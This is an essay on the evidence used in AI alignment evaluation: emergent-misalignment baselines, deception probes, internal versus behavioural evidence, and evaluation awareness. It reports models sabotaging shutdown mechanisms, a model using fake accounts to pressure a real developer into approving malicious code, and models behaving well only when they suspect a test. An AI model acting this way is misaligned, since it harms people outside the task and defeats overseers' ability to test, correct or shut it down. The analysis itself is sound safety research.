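| A reward for misleading causes false statements | False statements with and without the reward, allowing for ignorance and role-play | Probes for the correct answer; prompts that separate lying from acting |

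Gupta and colleagues divide evidence differently, into three levels. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has a harmful effect, such as misleading real users. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and the cause may be a prompt, a training signal or an internal component. Gupta's team took the grading of evidence in medicine as a precedent, but their levels are not a ranking, and a study can provide causal-mechanistic evidence without first showing any harm. Neither they nor Joshi and colleagues argue from the Russo–Williamson thesis. Functional claims are also causal, with the behaviour as the cause and the harm as the effect, so under the thesis they too need both a correlation and a mechanism.

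### How the correlations can mislead

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. After fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, a model may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The usual claim is that the bad examples cause the harmful answers. To test this, researchers need to know how often models give such answers after fine-tuning on harmless examples.

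Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on two odd but harmless datasets. One contained 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in art, music and the like. The other contained 200 ordinary questions with sensible answers that involved manure, stool samples and similar subjects. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 150 times each, and had another model, GPT-4o mini, score the answers. Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.88%) were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on the other dataset. An earlier study had reported 4.01% after fine-tuning on deliberately bad code.

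A rate of 4% or 5% after training on bad examples is therefore weak evidence that their badness was the cause, since any unusual training might have the same effect. This does not refute emergent misalignment in general, because a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on a legal dataset scored about 33% with the same judge and scoring method. The results from the harmless datasets also do not show why the misaligned answers appeared. The fine-tuning might have weakened the model's safety training, damaged its general abilities or done something else.

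The rates also depended on the scoring. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes, using two judge models and two rules for scores that fell exactly on a threshold. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. With the stricter threshold rule, changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.7% to 8.0%. A comparison within one study may still hold if the same judge scores both groups. Comparing rates across studies is much riskier, including comparing the rates for the harmless datasets with the earlier 4.01%.

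Probes can mislead in a similar way. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The test text was often false but not deceptive, because the model was openly doing what the prompt asked. Both probes raised false alarms at least 87% of the time in each of three cases: when the model was sarcastic, when it played a game of "wrong answers only", and when it recited an actor's line about a grandmother's urgent surgery. The rate stayed below 36% when the model paraphrased or translated a character's lie, or spoke as a visiting alien. When it spoke as a medieval peasant, one probe raised false alarms 96% of the time and the other 4%.

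The probes had apparently learned to detect something that accompanied deception in their training data, such as falsehood or role-play, rather than the intent to deceive. Anyone who used them to catch lies would get many false alarms. A probe for known falsehoods, though, would be right to flag a model playing "wrong answers only", since the model presumably has the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues do not extend the result to probes of other designs or to other models.

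### Where AI models differ from patients

In medicine, researchers may doubt that any mechanism could connect A to B, as with the retroactive prayers, but in an AI model every output results from a sequence of calculations that starts with the input. Suppose researchers change one feature of a prompt and keep everything else the same, including any random choices the program makes. If the output changes, the feature caused the change, and some mechanism must have carried its effect to the output. Researchers can also overwrite the model's internals and rerun the same prompt as often as they like, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. One experiment can therefore establish both the correlation and the existence of a mechanism. Defenders of the thesis can accept this for the same reason they accept that people knew water made raki cloudy.

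Object pluralism adds little to a well-controlled experiment for narrow claims of this kind, but it is more useful for claims about how a model normally works. Adding a vector to the activations may make a model refuse, but Joshi and colleagues warn that the vector may mix several concepts or may not work through the model's natural computation. Similarly, a sleeping pill causes sleep, but its effect doesn't show how people fall asleep unaided. To show that a component normally causes refusal, researchers also need evidence that harmful prompts activate it without intervention.

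Interventions can also miss real causes. If several pathways in a network can produce the same behaviour, a second may take over when researchers remove the first. The behaviour then stays the same, even though the first pathway caused it in the ordinary run. The unstable atom with two routes to its ground state is the same kind of exception. Such exceptions could be common in neural networks, and "normally" would then have to cover many of them.

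Complete access to a model does not guarantee a correct explanation of it. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Méloux and colleagues in which interpretability methods produced explanations even for random networks, where there was nothing meaningful to explain. Howick's warning that people's understanding of mechanisms is usually incomplete also applies to AI models, even though researchers can inspect every number in the network.

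Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, raises the more basic objection that models do not contain causes at all. Researchers define a model as a mathematical function fitted to data. On this view, software in general is an abstract specification, distinct from any computer that runs it. If a faulty chip produces a wrong answer, the computer has failed to follow the specification, which has not changed. Causes belong to the computer, but the model's output still depends on its inputs, internal parameters and training data, because different ones could have led to a different output. For example, facial recognition systems were less accurate for people with darker skin because the training data contained too few of them, and more representative data reduced the gap. Buijsman counts this as a genuine explanation, but not strictly a causal one.

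If this is right, the thesis does not apply to a model considered purely as mathematics, where a proof could establish that an output depends on an input without any study of either kind. The thesis still applies to the systems people run. Buijsman agrees that running a model on a computer is a causal process, and that the computer gives the same answers as the abstract model unless something malfunctions. When an AI agent deletes someone's files, a physical machine has deleted them, and what made it do so is an ordinary causal question. Buijsman also thinks the easiest way to find out how an output depends on an input is usually to change the input and run the program again, which is what an evidential pluralist would do.

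## Whether behavioural or internal evidence should weigh more

Changing an input and running a model again is easy, but very different computations can produce the same outputs. People who ask whether a model is honest, or whether it understands something, usually care which computation produces the outputs. Researchers disagree about whether to investigate this by examining the model's internals or by designing better tests of its behaviour. The Russo–Williamson thesis does not settle the disagreement, because both approaches can provide evidence of a mechanism. Which evidence should weigh more depends on how good each kind is for AI models in particular.

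### The case for internal evidence

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, treats the problem as one of updating probabilities. An evaluator starts with several hypotheses about how a model does a task and gives each a prior probability. The evaluator then asks how likely the observed behaviour would be under each hypothesis. That depends partly on auxiliary factors, which affect performance without being part of the ability in question. Since the evaluator does not know exactly which of these were at work, the calculation averages over them:

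P(H | E) ∝ P(H) × Σₐ P(E | H, a) P(a | H)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the behaviour, and a is one possible state of the auxiliary factors.

With people, evaluators know a lot about both parts of this formula. Psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology rule out most of the strange ways someone might do a task, and psychologists understand attention, motivation and working memory fairly well. A good behavioural experiment can therefore distinguish between the few hypotheses that remain. With language models, evaluators have weak priors about what strategies training produces and know little about auxiliary factors such as the formatting of the prompt, how the program splits text into pieces, and the training data. Many hypotheses then fit the same behaviour about equally well. The talk concludes that mechanistic interpretability can distinguish between hypotheses where behaviour cannot.

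Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two mistakes that follow from judging models by human standards. One is to treat a failure as a lack of ability when an auxiliary factor caused it. The other is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because people would solve it differently. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which compares models' decisions with regularities found in human studies, rightly warns that similar choices do not show a shared mechanism. Given the first mistake, though, its further claim that different choices imply different mechanisms seems too strong. A model and a person could follow the same procedure and still choose differently because the layout of the question interfered with the model's performance.

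In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) traces the reliance on behaviour to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether their conversation can pass for a person's. Konigsberg compares AI evaluation to psychology before the late 1950s, when many psychologists refused to study anything but observable behaviour. Konigsberg argues that behavioural evidence is indispensable but cannot by itself support the claim that a system reasons or understands, because one system might work out its answers while another looks up the same answers in an enormous table.

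The philosopher Ned Block's imagined table, which holds a reply to every possible conversation, shows that behaviour cannot logically guarantee reasoning. The example is weaker as an argument about evidence, because nobody could build such a table, so the hypothesis that a model uses one starts with a prior close to zero. Partial memorisation is a much more realistic worry, and evaluators can often expose it by setting problems the model cannot have seen.

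### A worked example

Internal evidence can help when behavioural tests cannot distinguish between two hypotheses, though much depends on whether the internal method works. Suppose a model is either honest or honest only when it suspects a test, and each hypothesis starts at 50%. Both kinds of model have a 95% chance of passing an ordinary behavioural test, so even a thousand passes would leave each hypothesis at 50%.

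Now suppose researchers find the activations that represent being tested, suppress them and run the test again. An honest model still behaves well 90% of the time, but the other kind does so only 20% of the time. If the model behaves well, the probability that it is honest rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

But the researchers may have suppressed the wrong thing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they did, and that good behaviour is then 95% likely on both hypotheses. Overall, an honest model would behave well 92.5% of the time, and the other kind 57.5% of the time. The probability of honesty after good behaviour would be 0.925 / (0.925 + 0.575), or about 62%, so more than half of the gain would be lost. Even a 10% chance of this mistake would lower the probability from 82% to 77%.

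Doubt about whether the edit hits its target weakens the evidence from bad behaviour much less. If the edit is certain to hit, misbehaviour lowers the probability of honesty from 50% to 11%. If the edit has an even chance of missing, misbehaviour lowers the probability to 15%, because a missed edit rarely makes either kind of model misbehave. This assumes that the edit itself rarely damages an honest model's behaviour, which researchers can check by making an unrelated change of the same size to the activations.

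The same arithmetic applies to behavioural tests. A test that the model failed to recognise half the time would also give 62%, provided that an unrecognised test had the same effect as a successful edit. So in cases like this one, which kind of evidence should weigh more depends on whether researchers are better at finding the right activations or at building tests that models do not recognise.

### The case for behaviour

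Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think current internal methods are too fragile to support the claims people base on them. They criticise attempts to show that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions by finding an internal state with the right features. A belief, for example, is supposed to be usually accurate, fit with the model's other beliefs, appear across different topics and guide what the model does.

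Researchers have looked for such states by training probes on true and false statements. One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later work found more general representations of truth, but Friedman and Duede see no consensus. They add that a probe might be detecting something that nearly coincides with truth, such as what experts widely believe.

Their main objection is that probes cannot separate belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer might accept for the duration of a trial that a client is innocent. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be reasonably coherent, so one internal state could satisfy the criteria for both. Unlike belief, which responds to evidence, acceptance changes with the practical stakes. To tell them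 apart, researchers would have to change the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, and see what the model does.

This is a good objection to inferring a model's beliefs from a single probe. It does not show that behaviour is generally better evidence than internal activity, since researchers could also run the probe while varying the stakes. Friedman and Duede would probably agree, since they want to combine internal tools with tests of behaviour across many settings. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use and the conversation so far.

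Geng and colleagues, for example, used behavioural tests to compare models' stated views, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with related choices, such as whether a model picked disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models debated the subject or simply read about it, both their stated views and their choices had shifted. Anyone deploying a model for long conversations needs to know this, whether or not the model really believes anything about plastics.

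Friedman and Duede also borrow the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would almost certainly have failed had it been false. The ordinary honesty test in the worked example is not severe, because a model that is honest only under test passes it 95% of the time. Friedman and Duede mention that models may change their behaviour when they detect that they are being observed, but they do not solve this problem.

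Researchers can put internal findings to severe tests too. If they say they have found the component responsible for lying, they should be able to predict how it will respond in situations they have not yet tried. The deception probes that Gupta and colleagues tested did badly by this standard, since they also responded to sarcasm and games of "wrong answers only".

*AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) offers another defence of behavioural evidence. People are quick to see minds in machines, as they did with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Some critics of AI evaluation therefore reject behaviour as evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for example, argue that a system trained only on text has no connection between words and the things they refer to, so its fluency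 is not evidence of understanding.

Rushing argues that the rule has the absurd consequence of making success on a language test evidence against this connection between words and things, and failure evidence for it. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that understanding requires the connection, and that someone thinks a model has a 50% chance of having it and, if it does, a 40% chance of understanding. The overall chance of understanding is then 20%. Suppose they also think that success on the test would raise the 40% to 80%. If success must leave the overall chance at 20%, as the rule demands, the probability of the connection has to drop from 50% to 25%, because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

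A defender of the rule could say that it applies only when we already know that the theoretical requirement is missing. That avoids the absurdity but gives up most of the rule, because success is then some evidence of the ability for anyone unsure about the requirement. Rushing also rejects a weaker rule on which behaviour is always very slight evidence. Rushing argues that people who follow this rule either make the same mistake or have to believe that sophisticated behaviour is very common.

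The argument shows that behaviour provides some evidence, but how much depends on how well the rival hypotheses predict that behaviour. Rushing also explicitly sets aside models that recognise a test and hide what they can do, the case where behaviour is least informative.

### Do models resist being shut down?

Behavioural tests can help explain why a model resists shutdown. Gupta and colleagues describe a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow it. The study was about self-preservation, which might well produce this behaviour, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later found that much of it came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

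Researchers can test these explanations without looking at activations. If ambiguity is responsible, the sabotage should fall when the prompt makes clear that allowing shutdown takes priority over the task. If the model is protecting itself, the clarification should matter much less. Much of the evidence in this dispute came from better-controlled behavioural experiments, and it was evidence about mechanism because it separated rival accounts of how the prompt led to the sabotage. This counts against any strict requirement to study a model's internals before making claims about why it does something.

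Self-preservation could still explain some of the behaviour, because "much of it" does not mean all of it. Gupta and colleagues conclude only that the evidence may not yet distinguish self-preservation from the other explanations. More behavioural tests might help. For instance, researchers could give a model a task that shutdown would complete, so that a goal of completing the task and a goal of avoiding shutdown would lead to different choices.

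Behavioural tests worked well here because the rival explanations predicted different behaviour. They are much less informative when a model's good behaviour may be a response to signs that it is being tested.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked people uninvolved in the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to study the incident. They found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for that conclusion.

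Järviniemi and colleagues checked whether the model attacked because it thought nobody would get hurt. They asked it about the situation directly, and found that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said that attacking would harm real people. A sincere belief that everything was simulated is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model may have been doing something closer to acceptance, treating its targets as simulated for the purposes of the task. The direct question may also have prompted it to consider something it had not considered while working.

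Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that too easily concludes that its victims are not real is dangerous whether or not the conclusion is sincere.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. These explanations are close to the two hypotheses in the worked example, and good behaviour on an ordinary test does little to show which is right.

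The problem is large for the most recent models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the behavioural test in the worked example went unrecognised only 4% of the time, good behaviour would raise the probability of honesty from 50% to about 51%. This is a pessimistic way to use the figure, because a model that considers that it might be in a test may not conclude that it is, and may not behave any differently. But it shows how little evaluators can learn from good behaviour when the model may be behaving well only because it suspects a test.

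*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its safety tests. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

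These figures are not comparable with AISI's 96%, which measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected what it did. They also do not establish the causal claim in the scoring scale, that awareness of the test shaped the choice, because the investigators read the model's internal states without changing them and the judge inferred the connection. The model might have made the same choice without that awareness. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the representation, as in the worked example.

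cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, in either size or direction. Direction matters because awareness of a test need not improve behaviour. A model might behave more carefully because someone is watching, or more recklessly because it thinks the consequences are unreal, as Mythos 5 often seemed to. If both happened in different transcripts, the 43% would combine cases that make the model look safer than it is with cases that make it look more dangerous. Internal evidence could be very valuable here, but only the intervention would show how much to discount the model's good behaviour.

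Evaluators can set aside the question of a model's intentions when the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. A model's limits are usually easier to establish by testing than its intentions are, although a model that recognised a test could hide some of its abilities. These limits justify confidence only temporarily, because the same evidence about intentions would not justify as much confidence in a more capable model.
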